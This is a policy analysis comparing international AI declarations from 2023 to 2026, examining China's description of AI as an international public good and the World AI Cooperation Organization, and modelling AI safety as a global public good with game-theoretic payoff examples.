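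The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The closest passage concerns "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and recommends voluntary, industry-led measures. Twenty-six of the twenty-eight countries that had acknowledged possible catastrophic harm at Bletchley endorsed the declaration. Nigeria and Türkiye are not listed as endorsers, which does not necessarily mean they refused to join.

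Millennium Post's *AI for All* contrasts India's emphasis on economic growth and inclusion at the New Delhi summit with the frontier risks that it says dominated Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. That description fits Bletchley and the ministers in Seoul, but frontier risk was already absent from the Paris statement a year before New Delhi.

The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its signatories "take note" of several initiatives, including a charter on access to AI resources and a network of scientific institutions. In diplomacy, taking note of something does not mean approving it or promising to carry it out. TRT World accordingly found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

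The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft of the New Delhi declaration dated 10 February. The draft is almost identical to the final version and already lacks both "risk" and "safety", so leaders did not strip out stronger language during the summit itself. It is labelled "revised", however, so negotiators may have removed something earlier. The Hans India's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* describes intense deliberations, but there was little left to argue about by the time ministers and heads of government arrived.

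### The eight texts side by side

The table compares what each text contains. An act counts as checkable if an outsider could later establish whether somebody had done it.

| Text and date | Who agreed | Catastrophic risk? | Shared risk? | "Public good"? | Checkable act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Yes | Yes, "inherently international" | Once, in the everyday sense | Only another meeting in 2024 |
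| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | No | Not expressly | "Digital public goods" | In part: stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but none named |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes, "all states will be affected" | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "Severe" risks only | Not expressly | No | Nearly: proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
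| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | General Assembly, with US support | No | No | "Digital public goods" | Yes: a report on capacity-building |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN member states | No | Yes, "new risks for humanity" | "Digital public goods" | Yes: a scientific panel and a global dialogue |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | "Digital public goods" | Yes, on energy and access; none on frontier risk |
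| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN fund | No | No | No | No |

Governments did not call AI safety a public good, global or otherwise, in any of the eight texts. In four of them, they used the language of public goods for open technology that they wanted more people to have. In three texts, most recently in September 2024, they made the milder claim that the risk is shared. Only the first text mentions catastrophic harm.

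The scientists' phrase became prominent only with the Venice statement, which IDAIS issued on 8 September 2024 and which Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) publicised ten days later. Five of the eight texts were finished by then, and the Global Digital Compact was about to be. Paris and New Delhi are therefore the fair tests of whether governments passed over the phrase, and neither text contains it. Nothing in these texts indicates that a government proposed the wording for others to refuse, so its absence falls short of a rejection.

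### How rivals could sign the same words

Vague wording made the declarations easier to sign, partly because it let each government decide what the words required of it. A state that promises to act "as appropriate", in line with its "national circumstances", can hardly break the promise, because it decides what is appropriate. American and Chinese officials could both sign at Bletchley without agreeing on which models were dangerous or what either country should do about them.

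Governments also excluded military uses of AI, the subject on which rivals trust each other least, from both General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact. The version of the Paris text in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes a note that it covers only civil AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This made agreement easier, but it also removed most of what common security is about. A government could endorse every one of these texts and continue building AI for cyberattack or the battlefield.

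The leaders in Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity interrelated and did not rank them, so each signatory can use the declaration to support its own priority. A country that wants tighter testing can cite safety, one that fears regulation can cite innovation, and developing countries can cite inclusivity.

The more specific texts on safety tended to attract fewer countries. Ten joined the talks on testing at Bletchley and twenty-seven accepted the severe-risk language in Seoul, both times without China, while ninety signed in New Delhi. These are only a few cases, and the hosts did not invite the same countries each time, so the numbers are not enough to establish that specific wording led any country to stay out.

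Paris is the main exception, since the United States and Britain refused to sign a text that would have required almost nothing of them. Both signed again in New Delhi, where the text differed mostly in its treatment of governance. In Paris the signatories wanted to strengthen coordination in international governance and reaffirmed the plan for a UN dialogue. In New Delhi they promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty" and left out the UN process. For a government wary of international oversight, as the American one had become, that difference could matter more than anything in either text about safety.

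## How China presents AI as an international public good

China signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and its government also issued its own texts during those years. In 2023 Chinese officials described AI governance as a shared task. In 2025 they began to call AI a public good, and they have since used the term for both the technology and China's help to other countries with it. They did not apply the term to safety in any of the main texts, although the scientists in Venice had done so.

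### The official wording

The first of these texts, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The ministry called AI governance "a common task faced by all countries in the world" and wrote of "unpredictable risks", but did not use the words "public good". It was most specific about access, saying that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size or social system, and that developers should release AI on open-source terms. It also opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese diplomats generally use for sanctions and export controls. On safety, it wanted AI to remain under human control at all times and urged major countries to be prudent with military AI, a subject the 2024 UN texts left out.

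The initiative endorses "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", which resembles Olof Palme's concept of common security. But the ministry did not explain how two rivals could reassure each other, which was the core of Palme's concept.

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* followed in July 2024. Its key sentence is that "only through global cooperation and a collective effort" can humanity realise the full potential of AI, so countries are meant to share the technology's benefits. Its safety section covers data protection, hacking, disinformation and criminal use. Chinese academics published their report on AI safety as a global public good in the same month, but the declaration does not use their phrase.

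In April 2025, Chinese president Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI "can serve as a global public good that benefits humanity", according to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He also called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), noted that Xi also stressed the importance of Chinese superiority in AI at the session.

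Three months later, the government put the phrase into a formal document, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Its official English version describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Chinese original is weaker. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated it as saying that AI "can also serve as" such a good. Officials' spoken wording also varied. Premier Li Qiang said that AI "should become" an international public good, as CGTN (2025) reported, while the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that it "is a global public good", according to KBC's *Toward a Shared Future*.

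The claim that AI "is" an international public good is mostly false of commercial models, while saying that it "can" or "should" be one only states an aim.

Safety is the tenth of the plan's thirteen points, after energy use, technical standards and AI in public services. The ministry proposed risk testing, sharing information about threats, emergency response and more investment in making systems interpretable. These are close to the measures that the Venice signatories wanted to fund as a public good, but the ministry presented them as one area of governance among many.

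Xi returned to the phrase in November 2025 at a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where he promoted a new international organisation for AI. Press reports differ on what he meant. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* says the organisation would make AI a "public good for the international community". *Si Đinping prisustvovao 32. neformalnom sastanku lidera zemalja APEK-a*, in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, says it would supply the international community with AI public goods. A promise to supply particular services, as in Kurir's version, is much easier to keep than a promise to make the technology as a whole a public good.

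By July 2026 Xi had settled on the second meaning, at least in his own speeches. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China "is always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". His examples were mostly diplomatic, including China's UN resolution on capacity-building and the new organisation. He then promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings such as the African Union, and access for 30 countries to an AI-based weather warning system.

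Few of these are public goods in the economist's sense, and most of the package could more plainly be called development aid. A place on a training course is rival and excludable, since one official who takes it keeps another out. The weather system comes closer because a storm warning can reach everyone in a country at no extra cost, but China decides which 30 countries receive the system.

Two government plans came out at the same conference. The first quotes Xi's view that "AI should be an international public good that benefits humanity" and turns it into eight initiatives on matters such as data, computing power and governance, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the second plan was drafted "with the global public good in mind" and calls for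 tiered measures to prevent risk. This is the nearest Chinese officials have come to linking the term to safety, though the phrase probably just means the general welfare here.

In Shanghai, Xi spoke about the dangers of AI more directly than before, telling governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". But he presented this as a duty of each government, and he also complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security and place their own security above that of others. Xi's audience would have understood this complaint as criticism of the United States, whereas Palme had offered a similar thought as advice to both sides in a rivalry.

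The emphasis did not last until the next APEC summit, in Shenzhen in November 2026. In his remarks there, Xi called AI and the digital economy engines of growth but did not mention AI safety or public goods (Xi, 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*).

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, when he also called for AI to become a public good. A month before the founding ceremony, CGTN (2026) described it as a platform for cooperation on innovation and for "common development and prosperity". Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Unlike the summit declarations, the agreement is a treaty that governments then ratify, so it is the only binding text to result from China's talk of public goods.

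It is much less clear what the treaty binds its members to do about safety. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the treaty's purposes as promoting international cooperation and global governance, and ensuring that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry did not mention any duty to test models, report accidents or limit what developers may build.

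According to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, the organisation will help members exchange technology, align their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and introduce AI into industry and medicine. These activities all concern the spread of AI, but The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* also lists safety, along with standards and access, among the subjects that members will coordinate.

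The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and South Africa are among them. Eight more governments signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The total has since reached 38.

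The United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and Australia did not join the organisation, so China is the only member with leading frontier developers. Even if the organisation adopted strict safety rules, they would not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Joining the Chinese organisation does not mean taking China's side. The Rio Times reads Brazil's signature as a hedge, because the Brazilian government is also preparing an AI law modelled on the European Union's. Kazakhstan is a clearer case, because it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, three weeks before it helped found the Chinese organisation, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

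As of November 2026 the organisation existed mainly as an agreement. China's legislature had ratified it, according to Mchunu's (2026) blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, which relays a Foreign Ministry briefing. The spokesman, Guo, said China was taking the lead in ratifying and would now work to get the organisation physically running, with a focus on capacity-building in developing countries. Клерк.ру gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

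### Why developing countries want access

Some countries accepted China's offer because the complaint behind it is fair. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. The panel added that the divide extends beyond the use of finished products, because countries also lack the infrastructure, trained people and public institutions that would let them influence how the technology develops.

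This helps explain why governments put capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's Geneva meeting. A ministry with no computing power and few specialists cannot build a system suited to its country's languages and hospitals, or check a foreign supplier's safety claims. Access and safety therefore overlap more for countries in this position than for the United States or China.

Another argument concerns who makes the rules. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He objected to governance by a handful of countries or companies. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, made a similar argument about trade in November 2026, telling executives in Shenzhen that large economies cannot impose limits on small ones,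 according to Business Standard's *Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade, fair growth, says Xi Jinping*.

Iran has more particular reasons for joining. When its ambassador signed the agreement, he asked for international mechanisms for "equitable use of and access to AI", according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. The newspaper emphasised that the agreement sets no conditions about political systems or values. This obviously appeals to a government under heavy sanctions, but it also gives others reason to worry about what the organisation will spread.

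The weak point in the case for joining is that countries may only replace dependence on American suppliers with dependence on Chinese ones. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, doubts that China would put its promises of equality and diversity ahead of its political preferences. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference, she gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to rely less on Chinese models. Beijing seems very unlikely to support that project. Even so, she thinks China's offers matter to countries that have no frontier developer, which is most of the world.

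### What China did at home

A government that feared catastrophe from AI would presumably regulate its own developers first. China has issued guidance on frontier risk and set up an institution to discuss it, but has little binding law on the subject.

The guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024. It covers everyday problems such as biased output and leaked data, and also lists the possibility that AI systems could one day copy themselves, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. The second version, published a year later, gave more prominence to preventing loss of control. Official guidance therefore included the scientists' worst case well before Xi spoke of it in public. But the framework is advisory, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

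The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted around the Paris summit in February 2025. It brings together existing universities, laboratories and state research institutes, but it has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

China's binding rules on generative AI date from August 2023, earlier than those of most countries. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the rules place heavy emphasis on politically unacceptable content. The rules set no threshold for dangerous capabilities, so they have no separate category for models that could, for example, help design a pathogen. They cover only services offered to the public, so a dangerous system that a company has developed but not released is largely exempt.

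Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, similarly wrote in DigiChina's forum in July 2026 that China "emphasizes application safety and imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose systems on which developers build applications. None of the forum's contributors named a Chinese rule aimed at catastrophic risk.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. She bases this on Xi's call for new laws, technical monitoring and emergency response. But Xi had already asked the Politburo for much the same measures in April 2025, and the record on frontier risk in the fifteen months between the two calls consists mostly of repeated statements and revised guidance.

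### Three readings of China's motives

Those who think China's concern about AI risk is real point to a change in Xi's language. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that the Shanghai speech contains his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. "Controllability" had long been a theme of Chinese policy, but it can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Lu noticed that leaders used to mention safety near the end of their speeches, often as a brief courtesy, and that Xi moved it up. She thinks this is because officials saw catastrophic risk as remote while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are approaching the frontier.

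Arcesati finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share the international safety community's worry about AI systems with goals of their own. Lu leaves open whether China's shift is strategic or opportunistic, since a country that wants to sell AI abroad also benefits from looking responsible.

Schaefer sees a bid for leadership among developing countries. In her view, the new organisation lets China compete with the United States over global governance and draws poorer countries towards Chinese models and infrastructure. Free, open models serve the same purpose, because American companies offer few cheap alternatives. An earlier DigiChina *Forum* on the Politburo session of April 2025 also linked the phrase "global public good" to China's support for the Global South. It described that support more favourably, as a growing commitment to share technology and know-how.

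The language can also be read as **an argument against export controls**. If AI belongs to humanity, a country that withholds chips is depriving everyone of a common benefit. The policy digest *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents the organisation as China's alternative to an American approach built on export controls. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, saw the same contrast in a speech Xi gave to executives in November 2026, though he noted that Xi had not mentioned export controls or the United States. He told Business Standard that China wants to look like a partner in technology, "in contrast to Washington's more restrictive approach".

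The wording of the official texts supports this last reading more than its proponents point out. The ministry opposed "unilateral coercive measures" in 2023, the Shanghai Declaration called for countries to "avoid technical barriers" in 2024, the Action Plan called for the removal of such barriers in 2025, and Xi criticised the overstretching of national security in 2026. In these texts, the complaint about restrictions appears earlier than the term "public good" and recurs more consistently than any particular claim about danger.

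However, a government may fear losing control of AI, want influence in Africa and resent American chip rules all at once. China's choices when these three motives conflict would help show which matters most, and they are most likely to conflict over open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model during the Shanghai conference, and Xi used his speech there to encourage open source. Schaefer concludes that China is not ready to give up open source, despite the safety concerns. If regulators blocked the release of a popular open model because it had failed a test for dangerous capabilities, they would be giving up foreign influence for the sake of safety, which would be strong evidence that their concern about safety is real.

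Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open models, but she cannot tell whether the reason is safety or fear of losing know-how to foreigners. Restricting only foreign users would suggest the latter, while restricting Chinese companies too would be hard to explain except by the models' dangers. Either restriction would weaken China's case against American controls, because Beijing would be withholding technology too.

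The new organisation's budget will be better evidence than its membership list of why China is seeking leadership. Schaefer wants a broader range of countries to join before she believes it is gaining traction, but wider membership would show whether the bid was succeeding, not why China made it. If the training courses and regional centres use only Chinese models and equipment, the organisation will look like an export programme. Paying for independent testers in member countries would be much harder to explain as salesmanship, because they could find faults in Chinese products too.

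If China's public-good argument is aimed at export controls, China should make it less often when the controls ease and more often when they tighten. The evidence so far does not clearly fit that pattern. China and the United States agreed to a partial rollback of trade and technology controls just before the 2025 APEC summit, but Xi still called there for AI to be a public good. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips a year later, in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Xi's remarks to the leaders at that summit did not contain the phrase, though he may have left it out as a courtesy to Donald Trump, who was his guest.

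## The case that AI safety is a global public good

Unlike Chinese officials, the scientists in Venice called AI safety a public good. Their claim rests on the economic argument that each state, acting alone, will spend too little on preventing AI failures, because those failures can hurt people in other countries and knowledge of how to prevent them can serve everyone at once.

### Why states would invest too little

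Blomquist and colleagues made this argument most fully in March 2025. A company can use patents to restrict a new way of inspecting a model's internal workings, but AI researchers are used to publishing early and openly, so the method usually influences the whole field.

Any state can then wait for others to pay for safety. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the world undersupplied critical medical equipment and failed to distribute vaccines fairly. They add that a government may also fear that while it spends on safety, its rival will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Free riding and rivalry both lead to too little safety, but a declaration is more likely to help with some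 forms of the problem than others.

Some states might provide AI safety anyway because they have enough at stake themselves, which makes them what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group". The United States or China might enforce safety standards on its developers because an accident would hurt its own citizens first. Other countries would benefit from those standards too. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately can still provoke each other into racing, which would cancel part of the benefit.

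In the fullest statement of the case, they use the argument to justify public spending and international coordination, but they don't recommend any specific policy. They leave open how far the language of global public goods has driven collective action in the past, which they list as a question for future research.

*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) makes a related but different claim, that societies will flourish only if they recognise that the risks of transformative AI are global and manage the technology as a global public good. Transformative AI means AI that could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, only faster. Yoshua Bengio argues that it creates three new kinds of catastrophic risk: weak actors could cause destructive chaos, strong actors could concentrate power, and humans could lose control of rogue AI systems. The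 essay appeared in December 2025 in *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's collection about transformative AI.

Bengio, then, regards the technology, not its safety, as the good. He had said much the same in a 2025 talk, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises as a call not to leave advanced AI solely to market forces or geopolitical rivalry. In slides that the European Systemic Risk Board published, he wrote that artificial general intelligence "should be a global public good", which is a demand about who controls AI.

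The underinvestment argument fits two of Bengio's three risks, chaos and loss of control, fairly well, because precautions against them protect nearly everybody. It fits the third, concentration of power, badly. Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, asks who will control the power of AGI and to what ends. A government that expects to hold that power itself has little reason to help prevent its concentration. Public goods theory explains why people contribute too little to something they all want, but some governments may want the concentration of power that others fear.

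### Summation, weakest-link and best-shot goods

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that contributions can combine in other ways. If *x*ᵢ is the contribution of member *i* and *X* is the amount of the good that everybody gets, his three rules are:

- **Summation:** *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. Only the total matters, as with cuts in pollution.
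- **Weakest link:** *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The smallest contribution sets the level for all, as when each person looks after one link of a chain.
- **Best shot:** *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Only the largest contribution counts, as when a single discovery solves the problem.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, applied these rules to relations between states in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in a 2007 book. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because a disease that survives in one country is not eradicated. Polio vaccines were a best-shot good, because an American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for the research behind both the Salk and Sabin vaccines, which people now use around the world.

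Blomquist and colleagues give an AI safety example of each kind. Their summation good is the joint development of standards for assessing AI systems. It requires broad participation because developers might otherwise move to countries with lighter rules ("regulatory flight"). Their weakest-link good is basic safety capacity and monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI, since unsafe work in one place could endanger everyone. Their best-shot good is a breakthrough in a field such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system stays within set limits.

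Many real cases fall in between. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, for which the smallest or largest effort, respectively, counts most but other efforts still help. AI safety is probably often like this. A country with good safeguards is still exposed to a careless developer abroad, but those safeguards may help it detect an attack sooner and recover faster.

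A single AI safety problem can also change from one kind of good to another. Even if one laboratory discovered how to control a dangerous type of model, governments would still face a weakest-link problem, because the discovery would protect the world only if every developer of such models used it. Similarly, one country's researchers developed the polio vaccines, but eradication depends on every country.

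The breakthrough may not come at all. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said he really did not know whether researchers could make AI systems reliably follow human intentions before transformative AI arrives. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he prefers funding several cooperating non-profit laboratories, although a best-shot good seems to call for concentrating money on the most promising team. He wants several partly to avoid a single point of failure and partly to keep any one of them from gaining too much power.

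Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under the best-shot rule. A state that reduces its effort on a weakest-link good lowers the level for itself too, so it has little chance to free ride. Under best shot, everyone except the largest contributor can stop contributing. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions with players who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

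Barrett is more optimistic about some best-shot goods. A country will probably pay for one if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as the United States would have done for polio vaccines. But countries pay for what they need themselves, and research on tropical diseases lags because rich countries don't suffer from them. Similarly, a leading AI state might pay generously for methods that control its own models and neglect failures that mainly affect people elsewhere.

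### Five states and one safety measure

An example shows how much the type of good matters. Suppose each of five states can pay 10 for a safety measure. The table gives the result for one state after subtracting any payment of its own. The last row adds a race between the states.

| | All five pay | Nobody pays | It pays alone | It skips while the other four pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 10 | 0 | −6 | 16 |
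| Weakest link | 15 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Best shot | 15 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| Weakest link with a race | 15 | 0 | −10 | 20 |

**Summation.** Each payment of 10 gives every state 4, so it is worth 20 to the group but only 4 to the payer. A state that pays loses 6, whatever the others do. Nobody pays, even though each state would gain 10 if they all did. Being certain that the others will pay doesn't change a state's choice here, because it still saves 6 by keeping its money.

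In the weakest-link case, each state gets 25 if all five pay, and nothing otherwise. A state that pays gains 15 if the other four also pay and loses 10 if any of them does not. Paying is worthwhile if the chance that all four will pay exceeds 0.4, since 0.4 × 25 equals the 10 that the state pays. A small change in confidence can therefore reverse the decision. If a state thinks each of the others is 80 per cent likely to pay, independently of the rest, the chance that all four will is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and it should pay. At 75 per cent each, the chance falls to about 0.32, and it should not.

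The more states there are, the more confident each must be that the others will contribute. With two states, each needs to think the other is more than 40 per cent likely to contribute. With ten, the threshold is about 90 per cent for each of the others. With 28, the number of countries that first agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, it is about 97 per cent. These figures assume that states decide independently. If they tend to follow the same leader, the chance that all of them contribute is higher than the product of their individual chances. For dangers that arise only in the development of frontier models, only two or three states may matter, which makes the problem easier.

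In the **best-shot** case, each state gets 25 if at least one pays. Any state would rather pay alone, and gain 15, than see nobody pay. But it would prefer to gain 25 while another state pays, so the dispute is over who does. If the five cannot talk, they may all wait for another to pay. In the equilibrium where every state pays with the same probability, that probability is about 20 per cent, and there is about a 32 per cent chance that nobody pays. An agreement could solve this by naming the payer or by splitting the bill equally, in which case each state would pay 2 and gain 23.

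### What changes when states race

Now suppose that any state that skips the weakest-link measure gains 20, because its developers get ahead while the others spend time and money on safety. Cooperation gives only 15, so a state should skip even if it is sure the other four will adopt the measure.

The example is a prisoners' dilemma provided that the gain of 20 comes from being ahead of another state. In that case, if every state skips, nobody gains a lead and they all end up with 0 when they could have had 15. If all five states could keep 20 by skipping, they would be right to skip. Barrett (1999) writes that in a prisoners' dilemma played only once, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good", which means that states without a higher authority will not supply it. His 2007 book *Why cooperate?* has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, about agreeing what states ought not to do.

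If the gain from racing is small enough, a state's confidence that others will contribute can persuade it to contribute too. At a gain of 5, it needs to think each of the others is about 88 per cent likely to contribute. At a gain of 10, it needs about 95 per cent. At 15 or more, no amount of confidence is enough.

A race also makes a state's signature weaker evidence that it will comply. Without a race, a state that intends to skip the weakest-link measure gets a payoff of 0 whether or not the others take it. It gains nothing by deceiving them, so a promise to take the measure is fairly believable. In a race, a state that plans to skip the measure gains most when its rivals take it, so it has good reason to sign a declaration that encourages them to do so.

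A declaration could help states that are willing to contribute to AI safety if others do, but doubt that others will. It can make them more confident only if it says clearly what each state will do, and a promise to act "as appropriate" hardly does that. A declaration cannot by itself persuade a state that would rather not contribute even when every other state does, unless breaking its word has consequences, such as critics citing the declaration against it.

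Barrett draws the same division in his study of smallpox. If a country would eliminate the disease once all the others had done so, eradication is a coordination game, and countries need coordination more than enforcement. If it would refuse even then, eradication is a prisoners' dilemma. He thinks smallpox was a coordination game, helped by financial aid. Eradication cost about $100 million extra over roughly ten years and brought benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. The campaign still nearly failed, so the right incentives don't guarantee success.

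More generally, Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), lecture slides on a later article by Barrett, reports that states find it relatively easy to coordinate but struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements. Private information makes even coordination harder. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies weakest-link goods where each participant knows only its own costs, and finds several possible outcomes, of which even the best is inefficient. Governments that don't know how costly a rival finds AI safety are in a similar position.

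Three changes could turn the race back into a problem that states can solve if they have confidence in one another, and one is a penalty. In the example, any penalty above 5 reduces the reward for skipping to below 15. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, used trade sanctions as a penalty. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book, explains that the sanctions applied once enough countries had signed, which discouraged free riding and reassured countries that others would comply. But *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game. Even with good sanctions, states would need confidence in one another, so a declaration might work better alongside penalties than in place of them.

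Threats of punishment also have to be believable. Barrett explains that states carry out a threat only if they are better off doing so, and severe sanctions often hurt the countries that impose them. A government that depends on a rival's AI chips or models may therefore hesitate to cut off trade after a violation.

The payoffs would also change if governments thought AI was more dangerous. If they valued the measure at 40 instead of 25, cooperation would give each of them 30, more than the 20 from racing. Scientific advice could matter more here than a promise. Bengio's 2024 paper cites a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine learning researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A government that took those estimates seriously might change its mind about racing without trusting its rival any more than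 before.

The third is repetition. If the states face the same choice many times and can see who skipped, the others can respond by skipping too. The violator then gains 20 once and nothing afterward, while continued cooperation brings 15 each time. Cooperation can last if states value the next round at more than a quarter of the present one. A declaration could help by defining what counts as a violation. But this reasoning fails if the first state to build a much more powerful system gains a permanent lead, or if nobody can detect the violation in time. People who disagree about whether AI declarations can work often disagree, in effect, about how large and lasting that lead would be.

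### Objections to the concept

Secrecy is a problem because a good that its owner can withhold is not a public good. Companies appear to be disclosing less than before. ITU reports that Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal said prominent developers' model cards, which describe a model and its testing, contain less information than they used to. States may also want to keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead.

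Blomquist and colleagues reply that secrecy affects the tools more than the benefit. A company can hide its method, but if it uses that method to prevent a catastrophe, it cannot stop people abroad from benefiting. This argument is weaker when the company's own models are not the main danger, because other developers with equally dangerous models may lack the method, leaving the weakest link as weak as before. Blomquist and colleagues suggest disclosing methods selectively or through trusted intermediaries, so that others can adopt the main safety techniques without learning every sensitive detail.

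**Safety research can also make AI more capable.** A government may therefore refuse to share it, or may help a rival by sharing it. Blomquist and colleagues respond by distinguishing safety work that adds little capability from work that adds a lot. Testing protocols, incident response plans, access controls and shutdown mechanisms mostly add little. Methods for making advanced systems follow human intentions, and for supervising systems as they grow more capable, are much harder to separate from general AI progress. The distinction supports only part of the public-good argument, because the work that is easiest to share may do little to prevent loss of control, the risk that worries the scientists most.

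The overlap does reduce underinvestment. In the summation example, a state gets back only 4 of the 10 it pays. If the research also improves the state's own AI products and so brings in another 7, the state gets back 11 and will pay willingly. Developers have similar reasons to fund safety work that makes a model more reliable for customers. Public money is probably most useful for work with no such commercial return, such as incident response. States can also share this work at little risk. But governments would need to check what they were funding. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which developers present advances in capability as safety work.

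Calling AI safety a global public good may spread blame too widely, making the leading developers and states less accountable. It could also discourage private investment, because a company that has to pay for its safety advances and then share them may decide to produce fewer.

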